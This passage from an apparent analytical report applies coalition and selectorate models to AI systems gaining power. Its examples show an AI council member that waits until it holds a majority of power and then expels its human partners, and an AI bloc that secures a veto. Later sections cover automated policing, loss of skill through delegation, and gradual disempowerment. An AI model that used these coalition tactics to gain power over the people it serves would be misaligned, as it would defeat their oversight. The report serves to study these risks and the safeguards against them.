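The change is sudden because power matters only by determining which coalitions have more than half of the total. While the AI system's power is between 5 and 7, any two members have more than half and no single member does. Above 7, the AI system has more than half by itself, and the other coalitions no longer matter. If members divide a prize in proportion to their power, the AI system's share rises gradually from 42 to 50 per cent and then jumps to 100. A long period of peaceful cooperation is therefore no evidence that the arrangement is safe.

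Ties are an exception. If the AI system also has 4, it and the person with 4 can never expel each other, so they can safely form a pair and expel the person with 3.

While the AI system's power is below 7, the two people, who have 4 and 3, can expel it together. But the person with 3 has no good reason to help, because the person with 4 could expel them next. Both people may foresee that the AI system will pass 7 in a few years and still do nothing, because expelling it now would make the weaker person lose power sooner.

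An enforceable agreement between the two people to stay together would remove this obstacle. When the AI system has power 5, each person would rather pair with the other than with the system. The person with power 3 would have 3/7 of the power in that pair, compared with 3/8 in a pair with the system and 3/12 if all three stay. The person with power 4 would have 4/7, compared with 4/9 and 4/12. So the two people would expel the AI system, which is protected when pairs can't make binding agreements. If members could also bargain over shares, the system might offer one person more than the other person could, and the endless bidding of the earlier bargaining example would return.

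The two people have to make their agreement before the AI system's power passes 7. After that, they can't expel it even if they trust each other completely. An agreement that binds all three can still protect them if someone outside the group enforces it. A court can do this for a company board, but there might be nobody left to do it in a state where the AI system runs the police and the payments system.

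### Why a stricter rule for expulsion can backfire

When three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, requiring more than a simple majority of power for expulsion makes them safer only if the requirement is very strict.

| Share of power needed to expel | Final coalition | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | All three | Nobody |
| More than 60% | Person with 4 and the AI system | Person with 3 |
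| More than 65% | Person with 3 and the AI system | Person with 4 |
| More than 80% | All three | Nobody |

When expelling a member takes 60 per cent of the power, the AI system and the person with 4 units can expel the third member, because together they have 9 of the 12 units. The AI system then has 5/9 of the pair's power, or 56 per cent, which is too little to expel its partner. The stricter rule makes this pair worth forming because neither member can expel the other. At 65 per cent, a pair with the person who has 3 units is also safe, and the AI system prefers it because its own share is larger.

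That preference for weak partners also appears in research on dictatorships. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey, covers rulers who fear palace coups and the loss of their supporters, and who put loyalists in jobs that require competence. A council worried about its AI members might similarly choose less capable ones. This would keep their power below the threshold, but the council would get worse advice.

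Suppose all nine council members decide separately, and any majority of the current members can expel the others. A group of two is safe, because neither member has a majority. A group of three is unsafe, because two members can expel the third and then be safe themselves. Four is safe, because expelling anyone would leave an unsafe group of three. By the same reasoning, the only safe sizes up to nine are one, two, four and eight. Eight members would therefore expel the ninth and then stop. The model doesn't determine which member is expelled, because all nine have equal votes.

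If the four AI members act as a bloc, the answer changes. The five people have enough votes to expel the bloc, but the fifth of them would fear that the other four would then expel her. If one, two or three people joined the bloc in expelling the others, the bloc would have a majority of the remaining votes and could expel them too. The only safe move is for the bloc and four people to expel the fifth person. The AI members then hold four of the council's eight votes, so nothing can pass without them.

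The people would avoid this result if they could promise one another to keep all five human seats. A rule requiring the consent of, say, four people to expel a person would also prevent it. The rule would have to be in place before the AI members arrive, or before anyone knows which person is likely to be expelled, because the four who expect to stay would have little reason to support it later.

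These calculations assume that members care only about power, know exactly how much everyone has, and can expel others without effort or penalty. Few company boards or town councils fit that description. The model is more useful for informal alliances and for governments that no court restrains. Uncertainty could also make the threshold at 7 less sharp. An AI system that can't tell whether its power is 6.9 or 7.1 risks a failed expulsion, after which the two people might be more willing to unite. But the people face the same uncertainty, and they might not learn that the system has passed 7 until it acts.

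### Extending the vote to improve government

Neither model explains what makes B better than A. The history of the vote offers some reasons why people who hold power might want to share it. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* divides theories of why elites extend the vote into two families. In redistributive theories, an elite does so only to avoid something worse, usually a revolution, which the next section discusses. In collective-action theories, it does so to obtain valuable public projects that it can't finance alone. Scholars have explained voting rights in business corporations the same way.

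*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) shows how a majority of an elite can gain from sharing the vote even if the people outside it pose no threat. Politicians can offer favours to particular voters or a public good that benefits everyone. When few people can vote, favours are the more effective way to win elections. They go to swing voters, whose support is uncertain, while other members of the elite get little. When more people can vote, politicians have to spread favours more thinly, so the public good becomes a better way to win votes.

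For example, two candidates compete to chair the council, and the winner controls a budget of 15. Two people always support the first candidate and two always support the second, so person 3 decides the election. Either candidate can spend the money on favours or on a hospital that is worth 6 to each member. Both promise person 3 the full 15 in favours, and the other four people get nothing.

If the four AI members join and are also swing voters who value the hospital at 6, a candidate with two loyal supporters needs three of the five swing voters. The candidate can give each of those three only 5 from the budget, so a promise to build the hospital wins. People 1, 2, 4 and 5 each gain 6 and so have a reason to admit the AI members, while person 3 drops from 15 to 6.

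The main evidence for this theory is the change in British politics and public spending in the nineteenth century. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Cities badly needed them. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and richer residents could catch cholera from poorer ones. Poor relief, by contrast, fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite was simply buying off the poor.

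Lizzeri and Persico cite research by Phillips and Wetherell, who found that before the first reform in 1832, someone who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next election. After the reform, voters became much more loyal to one party, which fits a shift from selling their votes to choosing between programmes.

The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Fast-growing cities might have built more sewers under the old electorate too, although most historians of local government whom Lizzeri and Persico consulted think the old system hindered this. Direct taxes rose after 1870, and the legalisation of strikes probably raised wages, so workers may have gained in ways that don't show up in figures on poor relief. Lizzeri and Persico claim only that their explanation doesn't depend on popular pressure, not that there was none.

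Whether their theory carries over to AI members depends on what can win an AI member's vote. A system that judges proposals only by their public benefit would strengthen the mechanism, because nobody could win its vote with favours. But if one supplier controls all four AI members, they don't have separate interests, and a candidate can win all four votes by promising that supplier the whole budget. With two loyal supporters as well, the candidate has six of nine votes. The council would then get no hospital, and the favours would go to the supplier instead of to person 3.

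The wider collective-action argument has a similar problem. In the British case, the new voters themselves could pay taxes and contribute to public projects. An AI member may bring skills and computing power, but its supplier owns these and could sell them to the council without getting a seat. The supplier might still demand a seat to protect a large investment, much as an investor in a company wants a vote. The council would then be sharing power with the supplier rather than the AI, and should compare the offer with an ordinary service contract.

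### Handing over control to make a promise credible

William Jack and Roger Lagunoff (2006), in *Dynamic Enfranchisement*, give another reason why voters might extend the vote voluntarily. In their model, the current voters choose today's policy and who may vote tomorrow. Citizens outside the government also make private decisions, such as how much to invest, based on the policies they expect. The middle voter may therefore hand power to somebody with different preferences, because she benefits from how other people then act.

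In the hospital budget example, the five people want to spend from 1 to 5 million, and person 3 is in the middle. A donor will pay for the building if the council then spends at least 4 million a year running it. Person 3 would accept 4 million in return for the building, but the donor foresees that she would vote for 3 million once it is built, and so doesn't pay.

Suppose the council first admits two AI members with instructions to support 5. The seven preferred amounts are now 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the middle one is 4. The donor can rely on future spending and therefore pays for the building. Person 3 no longer holds the middle position, but she prefers this result to keeping control and having no building.

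Admitting an AI member could be an unusually good or unusually bad way for a council to commit itself to a donor. A new human member might turn out to have different views or change her mind, whereas the council can publish an AI member's instructions and test how it votes. But if the council can rewrite those instructions after the donor has paid, admitting the AI member doesn't commit the council to anything. If only the supplier can rewrite them, the donor has to trust the supplier instead. The theory therefore applies only to AI members whose instructions neither the council nor the supplier can easily change.

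That condition conflicts with other reasons for caution. A system the council can't correct gives the donor a better guarantee, but it is a worse member if its instructions turn out to be wrong. The council could limit the damage by locking the instructions for only one question and a set number of years.

### Newcomers as future voters

*Voting for Voters*, by Salvador Barberà, Michael Maschler and Jonathan Shalev, models a society that elects its own members. The founders and the candidates are fixed, and the society holds an election at the start of each of k periods. One vote is enough to admit a candidate, and voters can support as many candidates as they like. Founders and newcomers care about who the other members are while they belong to the society.

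In this setting, voters judge a candidate both as a companion and as a future voter. Barberà and colleagues point out that members may delay admitting an attractive candidate who would later vote against their wishes, or hurry to admit an unattractive one whose vote they need.

For example, suppose the society lasts for three years, and every founder values system L at 1 per year and system M at −3. No founder would ever vote for M, but L would vote for M at the first election after joining.

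| L joins in | Years with L | Years with M | Value to each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Year 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The founders wait until the last year to admit L, when no elections remain in which L could vote. They go without a useful member for two years only because membership includes the right to elect others. If they could withhold that right, they would admit L at once and get 3 each.

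Of all these theories, this one carries over to AI members most directly, because it only requires them to vote on later admissions, not to pay taxes, value a hospital or resist bribes. The solution, admitting members who can't vote on membership, is also easier to apply to an AI member than to a person. Many people would object to a permanent class of such human members, but fewer would object to an AI member that votes on budgets and contracts but not on admissions. For the council, this would work much like the human veto and make B stable.

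Admission by a single vote would be dangerous here, because person 5 alone could move the council towards C. Majority rule at least requires two more people to agree, but it applies only to new seats. When a supplier replaces the model behind an existing AI member, the name on the list stays the same, but the system may vote differently on everything, including admissions. To control its own membership, a council would have to treat a major update as a new candidate and vote on it again.

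## When rulers need fewer human supporters

Whoever wins a vote usually needs other people's help to carry out the decision, which this report has left out so far. Suppose the council votes to cut off water to households that owe it money, and any 60 of the town's 100 employees can do the job. If 41 employees refuse, the water stays on, although none of them has a vote. They have this power because the council needs their work. If AI systems take over most of the work, so that any five employees are enough, 96 would have to refuse to keep the water on. The council's decisive coalitions stay the same, but the employees lose nearly all their power to block.

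National governments depend on people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state serves its citizens partly because it depends on them, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator's supporters can desert or overthrow him, and warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could end his dependence on them. Two older theories help work out what would follow. Selectorate theory deals with the supporters a ruler has to keep, and the theory of democratisation under threat deals with outsiders who might revolt.

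### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is the S people who have some say in who leads. The winning coalition is the W members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Here the term means the particular supporters a leader relies on, not any group that could win. Everyone in the country outside the selectorate is disenfranchised.

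The leader can spend money on public goods that benefit everybody, such as clean water, or on private goods that go only to the winning coalition, such as cash and contracts. Suppose S is 1,000 and the leader has 1,000 to spend on private goods. If the leader loses power, a successor picks a new coalition of the same size at random from the selectorate, so each current supporter has a W/S chance of being included.

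| W | S | Reward per supporter | Chance of a place under a successor | Expected reward under a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Cutting W from 100 to 10 makes each remaining supporter ten times richer and ten times less likely to keep a place if the leader falls. Both changes make supporters more loyal. If S also falls to 100, their chance of keeping a place returns to 10 per cent, because the successor has fewer people to choose from.

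The leader may not have to pay out the full 1,000 if supporters stay loyal for slightly more than they could expect under a successor. In the first row, that costs about 1 for each of 100 people, or 100 in all, and the leader can keep the other 900. In the second row it costs 10, and in the third 100. W/S is therefore the share of the money that the leader has to spend on loyalty. This simplified version assumes a challenger can't guarantee anyone a place in the new coalition. In the full theory, a challenger can reward the people who help in the takeover, which makes loyalty more expensive.

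The size of the coalition also matters to people outside it. Suppose the same 1,000 could buy clean water worth 15 to every resident. A coalition of 100 would prefer the water to 10 each in cash, but a coalition of ten would prefer 100 each in cash. With fewer than 67 supporters, each one's share of the cash is worth more than the water, so the coalition takes the money and the whole country goes without clean water.

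The theory's own example of this is King Leopold II. In Belgium, where he needed broad support, workers gained the right to strike and children gained legal protection. In Congo, which he controlled through a mercenary force, his rule relied on forced labour and millions died. But the two countries differed in much more than the size of W. Belgium had an elected parliament that wrote its laws, and Congo was under colonial rule.

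Statistical tests haven't settled the matter either. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the book's method failed to separate the effect of W from that of democracy in general, and that many of its results did not hold under a more direct control for democracy. The theory's authors replied with new tests, in which W still had an effect of its own. But the book scores W from features of the regime, such as whether the military runs it and how openly it selects its leader. If a dictator replaced nine-tenths of the police with machines, that score would stay the same, so even a successful test reveals little about the effects of automation.

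### Sharing power to prevent a revolt

Selectorate theory explains how a leader keeps supporters, but many elites have also given the vote to people who lacked it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that Western elites did this in the nineteenth century to prevent unrest and revolution. The last section contrasted this redistributive explanation with Lizzeri and Persico's.

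Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite gives up power instead of handing out money because it can't commit itself to future payments. A threat of revolt rarely lasts. Once it has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and people who foresee this won't accept a promise. The vote lets them set future taxes themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in the scientific background to that year's economics prize, also uses this commitment problem to explain why bad institutions last.

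In the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, the central condition that forces the elite to share power is that it can't pay people enough within one period to offset what they would gain by revolting, and the threat of revolt may fade before the elite finishes paying.

A simplified version shows how this works. The elite can pay people outside it at most 10 a year. A revolt is possible only in some years, each with probability q, and would give them r a year from then on. The elite pays only when a revolt is possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a promise made in such a year is worth as much to them as a steady yearly income of

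10 × (0.1 + 0.9q).

They accept the promise if it is worth at least r. If r is 4 and a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth 1.9, so they reject it even though the elite pays the full 10 immediately. Giving people the vote prevents a revolt if they can then collect more than 4 every year. If a revolt is possible every other year, the promise is worth 5.5, so the elite can keep power and pay only when a revolt is possible. A rare threat of revolt can therefore lead to democracy when a frequent one would not, because frequent threats make the elite's promises believable.

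Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the first proposition in their paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction. The corrected version is the one to use for the precise cases in which their model predicts reform. The example above relies only on the commitment problem.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, but also that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote in Europe from 1820 to 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat. They used revolutions in other countries to measure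 how threatened an elite felt. This is sensible because, in this kind of model, an elite that always concedes in time never faces a revolution at home, so counting local uprisings would miss the threat.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review, is more sceptical. It concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the driving force behind modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a weak test, since strikers and crowds can threaten an elite without guns. The review's alternative explanations are still plausible. Most European countries passed universal suffrage around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. Industrial employers also came to need educated workers.

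### What AI would have to replace

Under these explanations, which kind of automation would do the most damage depends on why elites shared power. Automated armies matter most if elites needed soldiers, while automated work matters more if they feared strikes. The table applies the two models to each case.

| What AI replaces | Effect on the supporters a ruler needs | Effect on the threat of revolt |
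|---|---|---|
| Work | Less need for skilled workers and their taxes | Strikes do less harm, but unemployed people have less to lose |
| Policing | Fewer officers and informers, so W falls | Revolts become rarer (lower q) and gain less (lower r) |
| Armed force | Fewer soldiers and commanders, so W falls | A revolt is less likely to win, so r falls |

Both models came before today's AI systems, so these effects are inferences from them. Nobody has proved or measured most of them.

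Suppose automated policing lowers r from 4 to 1.5 while q stays at 0.1. Occasional payments, worth 1.9, are then enough, and the elite no longer has to share power. If r falls to zero, it doesn't have to make payments either. But surveillance that only made revolts rarer could have the opposite effect. With r still at 4, a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.1 would make the elite's promises too weak, and the next serious threat would force it to extend the vote. In practice, surveillance would probably lower both r and q, so the result depends on which falls faster.

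Automating work could make strikes less effective, but it could also make people more willing to revolt if it causes mass unemployment. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, note that a revolution is most threatening when people have little to lose by joining it, as in a recession. AI could also make the elite richer, but this alone needn't favour either side. If the most the elite can pay and the gain from revolt both double, whichever was larger remains larger.

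In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Boix (2021) reaches a fairly mild conclusion about rich democracies and a darker one about dictatorships. He mentions the possibility of a robot police force but expects the larger effects to come from information. Dictators have trouble telling sincere support from pretence. If AI systems can identify disloyal supporters and likely protesters, a ruler can punish only those people, which takes fewer resources than repressing everybody and provokes less anger. In selectorate terms, this would make the existing coalition safer for the ruler without making it smaller.

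Some evidence for this effect already exists. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a study by Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases helped suppress the unrest. In those cases AI helped human police, but the government still needed them.

Carvalho thinks elites supported schools, healthcare and democratic government because they needed workers and feared disruption. If AI and robots did the work, he argues, elites would have no material reason to support these institutions or to fund the basic income that many people expect to replace wages. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. In his scenario, a rich family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. The family hardly buys or sells anything,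 so the state has few transactions to tax.

Carvalho calls this a tail risk and says his essay is speculative. The self-sufficient family is the least convincing part, since its robots would still need chips, metals and spare parts from others. Carvalho also treats the elite as having a common interest, but rival factions might still seek popular support against each other. He himself says citizens may have to rely on such rivalries.

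Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent for governments that don't depend on their citizens' work for revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that states which tax AI capital instead of wages would likewise lose their reason to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf states provide many services to their citizens but allow them little say in government. Von Knebel's review suggests that automated autocracies could do the same, and might be especially stable because people would have less reason to oppose them. The comparison with oil is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose political power than that most of them would become poor.

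Automation could also strengthen people outside the government. The same review mentions forecasts that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups other than states. That would make it riskier for rulers to ignore a discontented population, but it would also arm terrorists and criminals.

### Engineers and suppliers as essential supporters

An automated police force still needs people to maintain it and write its instructions. These people may be few, but they can be harder to replace than ordinary officers. In the water example, 96 employees had to refuse because any five of the 100 could do the job. If only six of them know how to run the AI systems, two refusals are enough to stop it.

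Needing fewer supporters (a smaller W) makes a ruler more secure only if there are plenty of replacements for them. Suppose ten engineers keep the automated police running, and only 20 people in the country can do the work. A successor would need ten of the same 20, so each engineer has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a place. In the simplified calculation, the ruler has to spend half of the 1,000 on loyalty, compared with a tenth when 100 supporters came from a pool of 1,000. If there is only one possible supplier, any successor would need it too, and the ruler might have to hand over everything.

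Some AI suppliers might have this kind of leverage. Carvalho warns that a few companies could withhold their systems from a whole country, much as workers withhold their labour in a national strike. He notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, produces. A ruler who already owned enough working chips could resist pressure from either company for a while, but not indefinitely. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a forum post, adds that AI depends on centralised infrastructure that is vulnerable to attack, so power could become both more concentrated and more fragile. That is a conjecture, and the outcome would depend on how well a government could protect or duplicate its data centres.

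If anyone could run a capable AI system on ordinary computers, suppliers would lose their leverage, and a ruler could govern with very few supporters. Carvalho expects workers to lose their bargaining power even then, because their employers wouldn't need them either.

Even where engineers have a lot of leverage, they are a poor substitute for a broad coalition. Ten well-paid engineers might use their position to demand more money and never object to how the ruler treats everyone else. The officers in a police force of 10,000 have friends and relatives in most neighbourhoods, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force will refuse only if its instructions and training lead it to, so its behaviour depends largely on who controls them. If a foreign supplier controls them, the ruler has to keep that supplier's support.

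### Votes and property without being needed

People may keep their votes after rulers and employers stop needing their work. Boix argues that elections then give politicians a reason to respond to the harm automation does. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. This is good evidence that rich democracies have been durable, but they all depended on human workers and taxpayers, so the record can't show whether wealth would protect a democracy that didn't depend on them.

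A decline in democracy wouldn't confirm the theory on its own, either. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to that year's V-Dem report, democracy had fallen to levels not seen since 1978, and that many of the world's 92 autocracies were becoming more repressive. Much of that decline happened before AI could replace many workers or police officers, so it must have other causes.

Votes also protect people less if changing their minds becomes cheap. *Polarization by Design* (2025) formally models an elite that needs majority approval but can pay to shape opinion. An elite that doesn't know which policies it will want later does best to keep the public almost evenly divided, because a small push can then produce a majority for either side. In the model, a single dominant elite moves society towards that division faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Two competing elites can produce either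 consensus or polarisation. In the single-elite case, people would still decide every election, but the elite could get the result it wanted at little cost.

Property could replace some of the income that people lose. Boix suggests giving everyone a fixed amount of capital at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots, if AI creates a permanently unemployed class. The capital would give people an income whether or not anyone needed their work. But a ruler who controls the courts and the police can take property away, so property is safest where people also have votes.

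Whether owners of AI will accept democracy may depend on how easily they can move their assets. Boix expected digital know-how to be easy to move abroad, which would limit how heavily a majority could tax it and give its owners less to fear from elections. Von Knebel raises the opposite worry, that data and computing power may tie wealth to one place, as oil does. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's computing needs have increased both investment in fixed assets and the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators. This supports the comparison with oil, but it also means that voters can tax these assets if they act before they lose the power to do so.

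Voters may also influence how much automation happens. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model the choice under different political systems. In their model, as wealth becomes more concentrated, a democracy automates too little and a plutocracy, a government run by the rich, automates too much. When they fitted the model to American data, a change of political system could greatly shift workers' share of national income. If they are right, a small ruling coalition has a reason to speed up the automation that lets it stay small, while a broad electorate has a reason to slow it down.

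## Delegation, lost skills and taking decisions back

People who leave more and more decisions to AI systems can lose effective power even if every vote and rule stays the same. Suppose person 1 on the original council lets an AI system handle her vote on routine contracts but keeps the right to step in. The council still has five human votes and ten minimal decisive coalitions, so it is no closer to the end state in which one coalition decides everything. But her influence over contracts now depends on how often she steps in and whether she could still judge a contract if she did.

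### A person and an AI system sharing one decision

*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) models a "hybrid coalition" of a person and an AI system that repeatedly face the same decision. In each round both propose an action, and only one proposal takes effect. A delegation variable, λ, is 1 if the person's proposal takes effect and 0 if the AI system's does.

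A rule sets λ in each round by comparing the two sides' policies, meaning how likely each side is to propose each action. The distance between policies P and Q is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

J = S((P + Q)/2) − S(P)/2 − S(Q)/2.

Here S is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy is. J runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. The AI system decides if J is at or below a lower threshold, and the person decides if J is at or above an upper threshold. In between, the person decides with probability J. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó call this "human arbitration" because the person has the final say when the person and the AI system clearly disagree.

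The next table applies the rule to person 1, who approves 80 per cent of contracts. The thresholds are 0.20 and 0.35, which are among the values they tested.

| AI system approves | Divergence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | Person 1 |
| 20% | 0.28 | Person 1 in 28% of cases, otherwise the AI system |
| 30% | 0.19 | AI system |
| 80% | 0 | AI system |

An AI system that approves 30 per cent of contracts therefore counts as agreeing with someone who approves 80 per cent. The lower threshold of 0.20 is the strictest they tried. At the loosest threshold, 0.70, a system that rejected every contract would also count as agreeing with that person.

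After each round, the AI system's policy moves a small step towards the action that took effect. Person 1's policy does the same, but only in rounds when the two count as agreeing. So while they disagree, the AI system learns mostly from Person 1. Once they count as agreeing, the AI system makes the decisions and Person 1 learns from it. Both policies then take the same step towards the same action, so the divergence keeps shrinking and never rises above the lower threshold again. Person 1 therefore never takes this kind of decision back, even though she still has the final say in a disagreement under the rule.

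Suppose the AI system began by approving 10 per cent of contracts and has learned from person 1 to approve 30 per cent. It now decides alone. If each round moves both policies 5 per cent of the way towards the latest action, the gap between them halves about every 14 rounds. In the long run the pair either approves everything or rejects everything, with a 70 per cent chance of rejecting everything.

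The framework's "equilibrium" is a long-run pattern in which the share of rounds spent in agreement settles. If that share is 1, the pair is "AI-dominant", and if it is 0, the pair is "human-dominant". This equilibrium differs from the usual one in game theory, where nobody can gain by acting differently, because the policies move towards whatever action took effect, whether or not it was good for anyone.

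The convergence theorem needs conditions that Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó mostly assume. If the steps shrink over time, they must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the divergence must settle down. If the step size is constant, the process must have a single long-run distribution. Human arbitration fails this last condition, because a pair that always approves or always rejects will continue to do so. The share of rounds in agreement still ends at 1 in both cases, so the failure affects the proof more than the conclusion.

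Their simulations used two situations, two possible actions and up to 50,000 rounds. By 15,000 rounds the divergence was effectively zero in most settings, which they interpret as robust alignment between the person and the AI system. This result also meets their own definition of AI dominance. Since the update rule pushes both policies together, their convergence is weak evidence of whose judgment prevailed. The council would learn more if person 1 decided some contracts without seeing the system's proposals, and kept doing so after handing over the rest.

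Sharing control can also make the pair's choices inconsistent. If the person ranks three options A, B, C and the AI system ranks them C, B, A, the person may choose A over B and B over C, and the AI system may then choose C over A. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, but here two members produce it by taking turns.

### How skill and delegation affect each other

Person 1's right to step in is worth less if she has forgotten how to judge a contract. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this loss with two equations. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate:

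dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first equation is learning minus forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn slowly when they know very little or are close to mastery. The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β. With the small number ε, people can start again from no skill.

In the second equation, K is the AI system's ability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the system is better than they are, with sensitivity γ, and when other people delegate, with strength δ. (This version treats everyone as average.)

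At a fixed point, neither skill nor delegation changes. The model has these:

- Full skill and no delegation, which is stable as long as K is below 1.
- No skill and full delegation, which is always stable.
- No skill and no delegation, which is unstable, and is a fixed point only if ε is zero.
- A dividing point in between, from which a small push leads either to full skill or to full dependence.

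Two groups with the same AI system can therefore end up in opposite states, full skill or full dependence, because they started differently. With the paper's baseline settings, the dividing point is at about 94 per cent skill and 9 per cent delegation when K is 0.85, and at about 98 per cent skill and 3 per cent delegation when K is 0.95. With a better AI system, a group can delegate less before its skill starts to collapse. When K reaches 1, the dividing point merges with the full-skill state, and only full dependence remains stable.

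Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skill and delegation varied partly by chance.

| AI ability, K | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill fell most steeply around K = 0.85, the paper's "critical threshold". The equations have no threshold there, because their stable states change only at K = 1. In the simulation, chance variation pushes people across the dividing line before K reaches 1. The simulated people start with about 80 per cent skill and 10 per cent delegation, and a different starting point could move the threshold.

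### Measured and assumed numbers

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rate, β | Four main studies of lost skill, with one measurement from each |
| Learning rate, α | School mathematics scores in 15 countries |
| AI ability, K | AI test scores divided by human experts' scores |
| Sensitivity γ, social pressure δ, relearning ε | Assumed |
| Scope, the share of tasks AI can do | Assumed to be 70 per cent |

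Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate from a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on exams without it after four sessions, which gives a rate of 0.047 per session. For pilots, they use a rate of 0.002 per month, based on a test of situational awareness that 38 per cent of them failed. Treating this failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill is a rough approximation. Each rate is fitted to a single measurement, so the fit is perfect whatever the true shape of the decline.

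The school scores are a better test because they cover several years. With internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the first equation fits 102 scores from PISA, an international school assessment, using three parameters. But scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as the pandemic or curriculum changes, and Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The test also leaves out the second equation, which produces the spiral of falling skill and growing delegation.

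The simulation's baseline rates don't match the school data either. It uses 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, but the rates derived from the scores are 0.013 and 0.004. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis", which seems the right level of confidence.

GPT-4 reached 0.86 on their measure of AI ability in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were exact, AI would have passed it years ago. But the measure averages four tests, including medical and bar exams, and a high exam score doesn't mean that a system can do the job.

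### How slowly skill returns

If everyone stops delegating, a group with no skill needs about 92 time units to reach half of full skill, according to the first equation. Learning is slowest at the start, so the first tenth of full skill takes about 50 of those units. The paper gives the time as around 2,000 units in one place and 77.8 in another. The 2,000 figure equals 1/(αε), which ignores how learning speeds up as skill returns. The 77.8 figure fits a group that still has 1 per cent of its skill when delegation stops.

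The next table compares losing skill with regaining it, using the baseline rates.

| Skill left | Time to fall there from 50%, delegating everything | Time to return to 50%, delegating nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 | 8 |
| 20% | 31 | 27 |
| 10% | 54 | 42 |
| 5% | 77 | 55 |
| 1% | 130 | 78 |

Recovering a skill takes about as long as losing it, or less. Park and colleagues claim that recovery is orders of magnitude slower than loss, but their equations don't support this for a group that stops delegating. The simulation's time units have no fixed length. If they were years, even 55 of them would be longer than a career, and the people who could teach the skill would be gone.

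In the model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI system is still there. When γ and δ are equal, as in the baseline, delegation falls only if H is greater than K + D. If K is 0.9 and people delegate a fifth of their work, even someone with full skill will delegate more. Recovery therefore needs something outside the equations, such as a rule that limits delegation.

Park and colleagues tested such rules with K at 0.9. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two-fifths raised it to 0.53. Final skill was also higher when the AI system was unavailable a quarter of the time (0.35) than when it never failed (0.13).

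People could also use the time they save to learn something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this slightly raised total skill while AI could do only one of the two tasks, but both skills collapsed once AI could do both.

Some skills are also safe to lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It counts losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. A council can safely forget how to add up a budget by hand, but it still needs someone who can tell when the budget leaves out the hospital's running costs.

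### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a similar handover across a whole society could leave people permanently powerless, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

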